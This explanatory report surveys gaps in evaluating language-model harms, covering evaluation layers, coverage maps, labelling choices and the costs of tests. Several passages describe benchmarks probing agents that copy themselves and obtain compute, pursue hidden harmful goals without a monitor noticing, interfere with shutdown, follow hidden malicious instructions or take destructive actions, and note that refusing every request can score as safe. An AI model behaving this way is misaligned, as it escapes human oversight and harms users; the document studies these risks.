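# Coverage gaps in evaluating the harms of language models on limited time and money

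## What a harm evaluation is and what counts as a gap

A harm evaluation is a planned measurement, with a stated method and result, of how an AI model could hurt people. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and write replies to users' prompts. Many now handle images and speech too. The companies that build these models, university researchers and government institutes all evaluate them. Buyers, regulators and ordinary users rely on the results, usually without repeating any test.

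No evaluator has the time or money to test a model for every harm, in every language, with every kind of user. Evaluators plan their work around harm categories, such as privacy leaks or help with cyberattacks. A coverage gap is a category, or part of one, for which a model has no adequate evaluation.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework and survey from Google DeepMind, breaks a typical evaluation into steps. The evaluator picks a target, such as bias, and turns it into something countable, such as how often a model links certain jobs to one gender. The evaluator then measures it and judges whether the result is good enough. Gaps can arise early in this process if the evaluator never picks a harm, or picks it but counts only a small part of it.

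### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on many models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents one for medical advice. It uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for help, and 1,000 variants of them with altered details. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and every model's recommendations are scored against those same ratings. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the model left out something the patient needed, so a benchmark that scored only dangerous statements would have missed most of them.

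Red teaming is open-ended probing by people or programs who try to make a model behave harmfully. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* reports that seven researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions worded to push them towards misleading answers. Two experts rated nearly 20% of the answers highly problematic. The article cautions that neutral wording would probably produce fewer errors. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026) quotes the lead author, Nicholas Tiller, as saying that many people ask exactly such questions. Either way, red teaming is better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it does. Red teaming also overlaps with benchmarks. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes its work as red teaming, although it used a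 set list of 222 patient questions. Physicians rated 888 chatbot answers to them and found 5% to 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

An uplift study compares how well people do a harm-relevant task with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and one group also had the leading models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from a large drop in success to a rise of about 2.6 times. People with models tended to get further through the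 intermediate steps.

Studies of real use measure what happens when people use a model in their ordinary work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers were randomly assigned to keep records with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

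An evaluation is first-party if the developer tests its own model and third-party if anyone else does. First-party results usually appear at release, in technical reports, blog posts or a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing it, OpenAI revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Third-party results appear mainly in academic papers and on leaderboards (public rankings of models). *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had to search 186 developer reports and 248 later sources for reported evaluations of social harms alone. Government institutes and specialist organisations also test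 some models in cooperation with the developer and publish their results separately.

### Three layers, and one harm followed through them

Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers by what they examine. At the capability layer, the evaluator studies the model and its output; at the human interaction layer, the people who use the model; and at the systemic impact layer, the institutions, economy or environment around it. Each layer adds context, which matters because whether a false answer hurts anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

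For false medical advice, results can differ widely between layers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) first tested the capability layer. They gave three models ten scenarios that doctors had written, each describing a person with symptoms at home. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, from self-care to an ambulance, in 56.3%.

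The same researchers then tested how well people did when using the models. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave some of them one of the three models, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named relevant conditions more often and chose the right action about as often. Transcripts explain part of the gap between these results and the models' results on their own. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very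 similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests at the capability layer to see whether they could have predicted this. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not track the results with people. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a second model, did better than real people, and their results matched real people's only weakly. The models in the experiment (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson argued that the company has since corrected some of the problems. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models. The mismatch between layers is harder to dismiss, since nobody would have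 seen it from the models' own scores.

A result at the human interaction layer also doesn't hold for everyone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model reached the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to discard. A developer who tested only on them would have concluded that the model helps people, but testing only on the public would have shown no benefit.

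There is less evidence at the systemic layer. KIOS, citing OpenAI, reports that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. If one in 10,000 of them came to serious harm, that would be 4,000 people a day, but an experiment with 1,298 participants would very probably miss harm that rare. An evaluation at this layer would have to measure whether people put off seeing a doctor, whether clinics fill with patients whom a chatbot has frightened, or whether trust in medical advice shifts. The Kenyan trial comes closest because it measured patient outcomes in a working health service. But its patients had already come to a clinic, so it cannot show what happens to people who ask a chatbot instead.

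Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, assign capability tests mainly to the model's developer, interaction tests to the companies that build applications on the model, and systemic studies to governments and other third parties. Most evaluations at the time were capability tests.

### How many things there are to test

Bean and colleagues tested one harm, in text, with British adults, in imagined situations at home. They could have varied each of those choices, and the number of possible tests is the product of the options:

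harm categories × languages × modalities × user groups × settings

A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, images or speech. A modest plan with 10 harm categories, 5 languages, 3 modalities and 4 user groups has 10 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 600 combinations for a single model in one setting. A sixth language adds 120. With the original five languages, adding a second setting, such as a clinic's own software as well as a general chatbot, doubles the total to 1,200.

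Real evaluations are far smaller. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), evaluators tested 5 harm categories in 10 languages on two models, or 50 combinations per model before counting differences in user or setting.

A list of what a test collection includes can mislead, because a collection with ten harm categories and five languages may not cover all fifty combinations. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French, and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. They write that developers routinely cite multilingual benchmarks covering a dozen or more languages as evidence of safety for people who don't speak English.

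Evaluators don't need to fill all 600 cells, because some combinations make no sense and some results surely carry over from one cell to its neighbours. But they would have to measure which results carry over.

### Four kinds of gap

An empty cell can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a gap exists because there is no method for evaluating a harm. Speech recognition works better in some dialects than in others, and the same may well be true of speech generation, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues knew of no tool for testing this. The evidence for such a gap is a literature search that finds no method, and testimony alone is weak evidence. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that there are no evaluations for bias, although Weidinger and colleagues had already counted 83 evaluations of representation harms, which include stereotyping. Perhaps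 the interviewee meant that none of these evaluations is good, but in that case methods exist and need to be improved.

In other cases a method exists but nobody has run it. The 2023 survey found no evaluations of generated video because nobody had yet applied the published tests for harmful video content to generative systems. Establishing this kind of gap requires a usable published method and the developer's confirmation that it did not run it. Filling the gap mostly takes staff time rather than invention, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that a test can lose its meaning outside the context it was designed for.

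A developer may also run a test and not publish the result, which outsiders can't distinguish from never running the test. *RedVox* (2026), a paper on a safety and fairness test for speech models, reviewed 38 existing models and found a documented safety evaluation for only 11. We can't tell from the documents whether the other models were tested. Reuel and colleagues score reports from 0 to 3 for detail, and a report earns a 1 if it states that the developer checks for a harm but gives no figures. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models and only vaguely for the most recent release in their sample. Because Meta had reported on bias before, the lack of a method can't explain the change, but outsiders can't tell from the reports whether the company stopped testing or stopped publishing. Internal records, an auditor with access, or candid staff could settle the question. A few of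 the developers' representatives whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed were candid, and one described bias as something the company downplays in the current political climate.

The easiest gap to overlook is one where a result has been published, but the test was too narrow or used too few items. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one model on 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in English and in machine translation into five other languages. An automatic classifier labelled none of the 75 English answers unsafe, but it flagged 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%). An English-only test would have found no unsafe answers. Even for English, 75 items are too few to rule out a low failure rate, since a model that failed on 4% of such requests would still get through all 75 without a failure about one time in twenty. The other languages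 produced between five and eight unsafe answers each, too few to rank the languages. To expose this kind of gap, an evaluator has to rerun the test with more items or under related conditions, such as another language, and see whether the result changes.

### Every gap is relative to a list

Finding gaps requires a list of harms to check against, and the lists differ. Weidinger and colleagues use six broad harm areas. Reuel and colleagues, who note that no list of social impacts is widely accepted, use seven dimensions from earlier work. The seven include the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, which the six-area list places under socioeconomic and environmental harms. If nobody evaluates labour conditions, one of the seven dimensions has no coverage, but the broader area in the six-area list may still appear partly covered. The seven dimensions also leave out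 biological weapons, so the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not count towards their coverage.

A longer list helps only with harms somebody has thought of. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evaluation will always miss some harms, so they want developers to keep monitoring models after release, log incidents, and give people who are harmed a quick way to seek redress.

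## How coverage is mapped and what the maps show

A coverage map is a table showing how many existing evaluations address each category of harm. To make one, researchers choose a list of harms, collect evaluations, assign each to a category and count them. Their choices at each step can change the result so much that a harm appears among the best tested on one map and untested on another.

### The field at the end of 2023

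*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) maps evaluations of systems that generate text, images, sound or video. It uses six broad harm areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, leaks of private or hazardous information, malicious use, harm to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Weidinger and colleagues' framework, which several of the same researchers worked on, also has six.

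They searched academic databases and the websites of AI policy organisations, read the system cards of major models, followed citations, and invited other researchers to submit evaluations they had missed. They included only publications that appeared between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and reported results from a generative system. The second condition excluded the published tests for harmful video.

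More than 200 evaluations met the conditions, and the great majority tested only text. Four tested audio output and none tested video, although systems that could generate convincing speech and music already existed. Ninety-five evaluations covered representation and toxicity, and 23% of those measured bias by checking whether a model links certain jobs to men or to women. Few evaluations covered malicious use, human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Studies of users or of wider effects were rare for every type of harm, though less so for autonomy and socioeconomic harms.

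Rauh and colleagues warn that the number of evaluations in an area can't establish that the area is well covered. An empty cell on their map means that they found no English-language publication with results from a generative system before the cut-off date. They take it as a sign that no ready-made test exists, which is too strong, because their video cells were empty even though usable tests may have existed.

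These counts are now out of date. Speech models have since gained dedicated safety tests, such as RedVox. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, about as many as the evaluations of all types that Rauh and colleagues collected. The field has clearly grown, but the two collections follow different rules, so they can't be compared to calculate a growth rate.

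The largest change is in tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found 40 safety benchmarks for agents published up to March 2026, only two of them from 2023. Some cover areas that had few tests on the older map. AgentHarm, for example, tests malicious use with 110 basic tasks in which a user asks an agent to commit fraud, cybercrime or other harmful acts. But agent benchmarks don't cover generated video, jobs or the environment, so their growth isn't evidence that those gaps have closed.

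### Choosing the list

Most lists of harms come from the research literature. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) instead draws its list from eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies that develop models. The researchers read every line, noted each risk named, and merged entries that differed only in wording, which gave 314 specific risks. They grouped these into 45 categories, the 45 into 16, and the 16 into four. For example, the group called operational misuse contains advice in heavily regulated industries, automated decision-making and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

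A developer can use a list made this way to check its tests against what regulators and its own policies forbid, but the list also shares the slant of its sources. The company documents are mostly acceptable use policies, which state what customers must not do with a model. The researchers left out the policies under which developers decide whether a model has become too capable in biology or cyberattack to release, so the list probably leans towards things people might do with a model and away from things a model might do by itself. The policies also name risks such as "undermining national unity". The paper notes that Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid some of these risks amount to censorship, so full coverage of the list isn't obviously a good thing.

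In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues compared three safety benchmarks with this list's 45 categories, not its 314 risks. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older test sets, covered 32 of the 45 (71%), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51%) and HarmBench covered 12 (about 26%). For 21 categories, at most one of the three benchmarks had any coverage. None of the three covered non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices, attempts to deter people from taking part in democracy, discrimination against people with protected characteristics, or automated decision-making, which matters in lending, housing and criminal justice.

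The choice of level affects these percentages. A benchmark with one question for each of the 45 categories would cover 100% of the categories, but if each question dealt with one specific risk, it would cover only 45 of the 314 risks (14%). Zeng and colleagues reasonably chose the middle level as a compromise between detail and generality, but a benchmark that covers 71% of the categories may cover a much smaller share of the risks inside them.

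The choice of list matters just as much. HarmBench has no gaps when measured against its own list of seven categories. Zeng and colleagues present a new benchmark in the same paper as their comparison, and they wrote it to cover all 314 risks, so it fills every gap the comparison reveals. A benchmark built from a list will naturally fit that list better than earlier benchmarks do, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

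### Collecting the evaluations

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counted individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. It used a list from the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, with 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. A language model labeled each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with every item on the list that the question tested.

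The counts were uneven. The model labelled 104,640 questions as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false information as fact. (Another table gives 106,680, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Another 56,249 tested discriminatory bias. Only 31 tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research. Prandi and colleagues conclude that developers are "flying blind" about potentially dangerous abilities.

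Whether this follows depends on which six benchmarks they chose. They started with 23 that appear in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They dropped tests of pure coding and mathematics, kept five of the rest, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59% of the corpus. Two of the six benchmarks deal directly with social bias or falsehoods. BBQ has 58,492 questions about stereotypes, and TruthfulQA has 790 meant to provoke false answers. The other four, which make up 70% of the corpus, test general knowledge and reasoning, and one would not expect them to contain much about weapons or escaping oversight.

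The table of 23 benchmarks also includes SecureBio, a specialist biosecurity test, and marks it as one that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SecureBio isn't in the corpus, although Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks mainly for their relevance to the capabilities on the list. The figure of 17 therefore describes six mostly general benchmarks and doesn't measure how many CBRN questions developers ask their models.

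Prandi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that companies also commission specialist and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo, but say they aimed to compare what the Code asks for with the public benchmarks that developers commonly cite as evidence. The comparison holds up well as a warning to regulators, who can learn almost nothing about biological weapons from high scores on MMLU and BBQ. But the stated aim doesn't explain why SecureBio is absent, since it appears in developers' public documents.

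The zeros for oversight and self-replication should be interpreted with the same care. Li and colleagues list six agent benchmarks whose main subject is autonomy and control. RepliBench (2025) contains 86 tasks that test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers, including whether it can extract a model's files and obtain computing power. SHADE-Arena (2025) gives an agent a hidden harmful objective alongside ordinary work and measures whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. A third benchmark, from 2026, ran more than 100,000 trials to test whether models interfere with attempts to shut them down. All of these put the model in a simulated workplace or computer system and watch what it does, so a corpus of written questions with fixed answers would miss them regardless of its size.

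Prandi and colleagues' map in *Bench-2-CoP* and Zeng and colleagues' comparison in *AIR-BENCH 2024* share no benchmarks, and their results conflict. Discriminatory bias is the second most tested item in *Bench-2-CoP*, and BBQ alone supplies 96% of the questions. The *AIR-BENCH 2024* comparison left out BBQ and shows no coverage of discrimination against people with protected characteristics. CBRN risks are nearly absent from *Bench-2-CoP*, but Zeng and colleagues describe them as a special focus of HarmBench. The two lists define harms somewhat differently, but most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. A claim that nobody tests for a harm therefore means little unless it names the tests the researchers examined.

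### Assigning tests to categories

People can sort 200 evaluations by hand, but Prandi and colleagues had 194,955 questions to sort, so they used a language model. To choose and check it, they had researchers with expertise in AI safety, ethics and regulation label a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. They compared three models with the experts and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did best. When it assigned a capability label, the experts agreed 78% of the time, and it found 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. For tendencies, the figures were 85% and 83%.

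This is decent evidence for the common categories but very little for the rare ones. If only 17 questions in the whole corpus concern CBRN threats, a sample of 597 would include at least one of them only about one time in twenty. If the model had overlooked nearly all such questions and the true number were 1,000, the experts would still have seen only about three. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a significant margin of error. That is plausible for self-replication, which is an unlikely topic for an exam question. The figure of 17 is less reliable, because it depends on how the model separates ordinary chemistry or biology from knowledge relevant to weapons.

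The meaning of the labels is a bigger problem than the model's accuracy in applying them. More than 88,000 of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, and they received the label because a model that answers an exam question wrongly has stated something false. Prandi and colleagues point out that not knowing an answer is different from making one up, and they consider TruthfulQA's 738 questions the better test. They also acknowledge that most of the 9,502 questions on handling several modalities only describe a diagram or picture in words. The 813 questions on misalignment with human values mostly ask about ethical theories and come from philosophy exams, so a model could answer them all correctly and still act against its users' wishes.

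These weaknesses grow when the researchers combine categories. The Code of Practice names four large risks but doesn't state which capabilities and tendencies belong to each, so Prandi and colleagues chose the links themselves and added the counts together.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of corpus | Largest component | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
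| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using abilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

Questions about hallucination and bias make up 94% of the count for harmful manipulation, and they make it look, by share of the corpus, like the one risk that evaluators have thoroughly tested. Most of the hallucination questions test for factual errors, such as giving the wrong date for a battle, which aren't manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the corpus, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. If Prandi and colleagues had counted only these, manipulation would have looked about as neglected as the other three risks.

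The 88.2% isn't strictly a share of questions either, because one question can carry several labels. The paper counts more than 212,000 labels for fewer than 195,000 questions, so adding categories together counts some questions more than once. Some categories also count towards more than one risk. The 813 misalignment questions appear under both manipulation and loss of control, and without them the total for loss of control would be 31.

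Li and colleagues handle partial matches more carefully, marking a risk as a benchmark's primary subject only if the benchmark explicitly sets out to evaluate it, and as secondary if some test cases involve it incidentally. The distinction matters most for robustness, which includes whether an agent acts on invented information and whether it behaves consistently when a task is reworded. No agent benchmark has robustness as its primary subject, but seven cover it partly. Counting only primary subjects would therefore show a complete gap, while counting every match would show more coverage than several other risks have as a primary subject.

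The first author alone made these assignments. Three language models then reviewed them and suggested no change in 99.1% of cells. Li and colleagues caution that this figure probably overstates the assignments' reliability, since the models were given the existing labels and may have been biased towards them. A second person labelling the benchmarks without seeing the first set of labels would have been a better check.

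### Counting cells, tests or questions

After labeling, the result still depends on the unit of counting. Li and colleagues count benchmarks. In their map, nine benchmarks have risks from several interacting agents as a primary subject, seven have risks to an agent's memory, six have autonomy, six have privacy, and three have risks to the surrounding environment, such as a household robot causing a fire. Each benchmark adds one to the total, whether it contains 2,000 test cases or 40 scenarios. If the map counted test cases instead, the largest benchmarks would dominate, as MMLU does in *Bench-2-CoP*.

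Prandi and colleagues tried to correct for benchmark size by calculating each category's share within each benchmark and then averaging the six shares. This gives small benchmarks more weight, sometimes far too much. The tendency to use abilities harmfully accounts for 0.95% of all questions, but its average share is 12.35%. Nearly all of that comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the model gave this label to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions, or 74%. It also gave the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions and the label for unreliable performance to 1,855. The most likely explanation is that the model attached all three labels to the same block of hard questions. Prandi and colleagues read the high average as a sign that harmful use is a priority in the exam, but it looks more like a labelling problem that averaging magnified.

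The gap between methods can be even wider. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks on language models by four targets and six techniques, in a grid of 24 cells. The three main benchmarks they examined reach at most six cells, or 25%. But about 80% of the 507 catalogued types of attack and method fall in those six cells, because researchers have concentrated on the same popular attacks as the people who build benchmarks. The 80% includes every type in a cell with at least one test, whether or not a benchmark tests that type. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because, they argue, the number of catalogued attacks reflects researchers' interest and not danger. That is a fair point, but counting cells treats every cell as equally dangerous, and there is no evidence for that either.

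### A filled cell and a good test

Coverage maps are most useful for showing where to look more closely. If a careful search turns up nothing in a cell, evaluators know where to look for an unpublished method or build a new one. Maps can also reveal dependence on a single test, as with BBQ's share of the bias questions. Researchers could measure whether gaps are closing by repeating the same search every year with the same list and rules. Comparing the existing maps can't show this, because each uses its own list and rules for what to include.

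A map of published tests also doesn't show whether anyone ran them on a particular model, a separate question that Reuel and colleagues' study of developers' reports addresses. For example, a buyer who wants to know whether a new model has passed SecureBio has to look in that model's system card.

A filled cell also doesn't mean that the test in it is good. Rauh and colleagues did no quality control on the evaluations in their collection and ask readers not to treat inclusion as an endorsement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the same review, 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples, which are test items that were easy to get. The survey also notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed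 to measure.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks their makers had defined in advance, for instance by sending a fixed set of prompts. Such a benchmark can fill a cell in a coverage map without revealing any failure its makers hadn't thought of. In addition, 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, ignoring how severe a failure is. A model that gives mildly rude replies in 2% of cases could get the same score as one that gives usable instructions for a poison in 2% of cases.

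The agent benchmarks show that a category can contain many benchmarks and still cover a narrow range of failures. Memory has seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues class six of them as dedicated to memory and stored information, although some of the six also cover other attacks, such as those on an agent's planning. All six test whether an attacker can corrupt what the agent stores or retrieves. None of the seven tests whether an agent loses an instruction such as "confirm before acting" when its record of its work becomes too long and it replaces the record with a summary. This failure needs no attacker, and Li and colleagues report that it has already led agents to take destructive actions in real use. A map that shows only counts would make memory look like one of the categories least in need of new benchmarks.

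Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 24 score agents on unsafe behaviour without also measuring whether they do useful work. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on these benchmarks despite being useless. Only five of the 40 run agents in live settings or in isolated software containers with real tools, so good results on the rest may not carry over to ordinary use.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks would rank them similarly. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the four benchmarks cover three different risks: harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, and pressure to break rules to reach a target. Four benchmarks are also too few to rule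 out some underlying agreement. But the result gives evaluators no reason to assume that a model that does well in one cell of the map will do well in another.

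## What an evaluation costs in money, staff time and access

To fill a gap in coverage, an evaluator needs people to write test items and experts to check them. The evaluator then pays for the model's replies and for a person or program to grade them. Some tests also need human participants, or secure handling of material that would be dangerous if it leaked. If the model isn't public yet, the evaluator needs the developer's permission to use it.

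### One-off and recurring costs

Evaluators mostly write and review items once, but they need model calls, grading and access again for every new model. The evaluation's design can determine whether expert rating has to be repeated. Wu and colleagues can score any new model against the ratings their physicians have already given, whereas physicians who judge a chatbot's own answers to patients have to rate each new chatbot's answers.

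*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to separate the two kinds of cost. This OpenAI benchmark tests whether an AI agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, as one measure of how far a model could do AI research by itself. The researchers wrote a marking scheme for each paper with one of its original authors, and the 20 schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. The researchers only had to do this work once, but each scheme took several weeks, and they found it hard to train other people to write the schemes well enough.

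Every new evaluation then costs money too. Running OpenAI's o1 model on one paper for up to 12 hours cost about $400 in fees, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so the researchers had a model do it for $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. They first had to check whether they could trust that model, a one-off task that meant grading attempts at five papers by hand and comparing the results.

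### What model calls cost

Asking a model written questions is cheap. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test of 500 questions, with 200 tokens per question and 500 per reply, would cost about $20. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.40, it would cost 11 cents. Grading can easily cost more than the replies, since a person spending two minutes on each answer would need nearly 17 hours to grade all 500.

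Large collections of questions cost more. In 2022, running HELM, a Stanford suite of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees per model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Evaluators can now make such collections much smaller and still rank models in nearly the same order.

Agents cost more to evaluate because they work through a task in many steps, each requiring another call to the model. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, which is less than $2 per attempt at a task and about $490 for one model on one benchmark. Costs vary widely around these averages. For GAIA, a benchmark in which agents search the web to answer complex questions, the Hugging Face article lists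 prices from $7.80 to $2,829 for running one agent through all the tasks once.

These cost differences grow with coverage. For the earlier plan with 600 combinations, asking one model 500 written questions per combination would cost about $12,000 in model calls at the Opus 4.1 price. Running an agent benchmark for each combination would cost nearly $300,000 at the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid, and $1.7 million at the highest price for GAIA.

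Much of the cost of an agent test depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. The Hugging Face article describes a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks. Paying more doesn't reliably improve the results. On a benchmark of web tasks, a set-up that cost $1,577 succeeded at 40% of the tasks, while one that cost $171 succeeded at 42%.

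The cheap set-up works for comparing products, but it's risky when the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability. If an agent fails to carry out a cyberattack with one scaffold, an attacker may still succeed with a better one, so the evaluator has to pay to test several.

Most of these prices also cover only one attempt per task. Running the whole *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* eight times would cost about $320,000. The Hugging Face article cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed eight times in a row. In a harm evaluation, an agent that does something destructive in one run out of eight will look safe in most single runs.

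Evaluations also take staff time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for running benchmarks, setting one up could take a person a week, and running it could take several more. After an expensive set of runs, they also found that the scaffold for one benchmark had leaked test data to the agent, and they had to discard the results.

None of the nine benchmarks was designed to measure harm, although agents in the logged runs did book flights with the wrong credit card. The prices are therefore only a guide to what an agent test of fraud or sabotage would cost. Such a test might cost less if its tasks are short, or more if someone has to build a realistic company for the agent to work in.

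### Studies with people

An experiment with people can be fairly cheap if they take part online. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) contains a budget of $11,000 to $15,000 for a study in which 750 people would each spend an hour discussing an issue with a model's help. That is at most $20 per person, including model calls and human facilitators for one group. These are planned costs, and they exclude the salaries of the researchers who would design the study and analyse the data.

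Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. The main practical barriers to research with human participants were time, funding and finding participants. Most of those surveyed worked at universities, so the result is weaker evidence about developers, who have more money and millions of users.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted the steps of building a virus, was far more expensive. It cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who ran it. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. (METR tests what AI systems can do by themselves.)

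METR gives no breakdown of the cost, but it's easy to see where the money went. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions and earned hourly pay, plus a bonus for finishing. They worked in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' together, so that the scientists who assessed them couldn't tell who had used a model.

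Keeping the study safe took further work. The team chose a harmless virus and designed the tasks so that participants couldn't combine what they produced into anything dangerous. An ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the study, and outside experts advised on whether it was safe to publish.

The trial cost $1.9 million but did not give a clear answer. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without a model and 40.4% with one, and on that assumption 75 people per group would have been enough. Only about 6% of each group completed them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a 90% chance would have required about 440 people per group.

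Individual tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that 69% of people with models grew human cells over several generations, compared with 55% of those without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The results were also out of date when they appeared. The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst the newest models could do.

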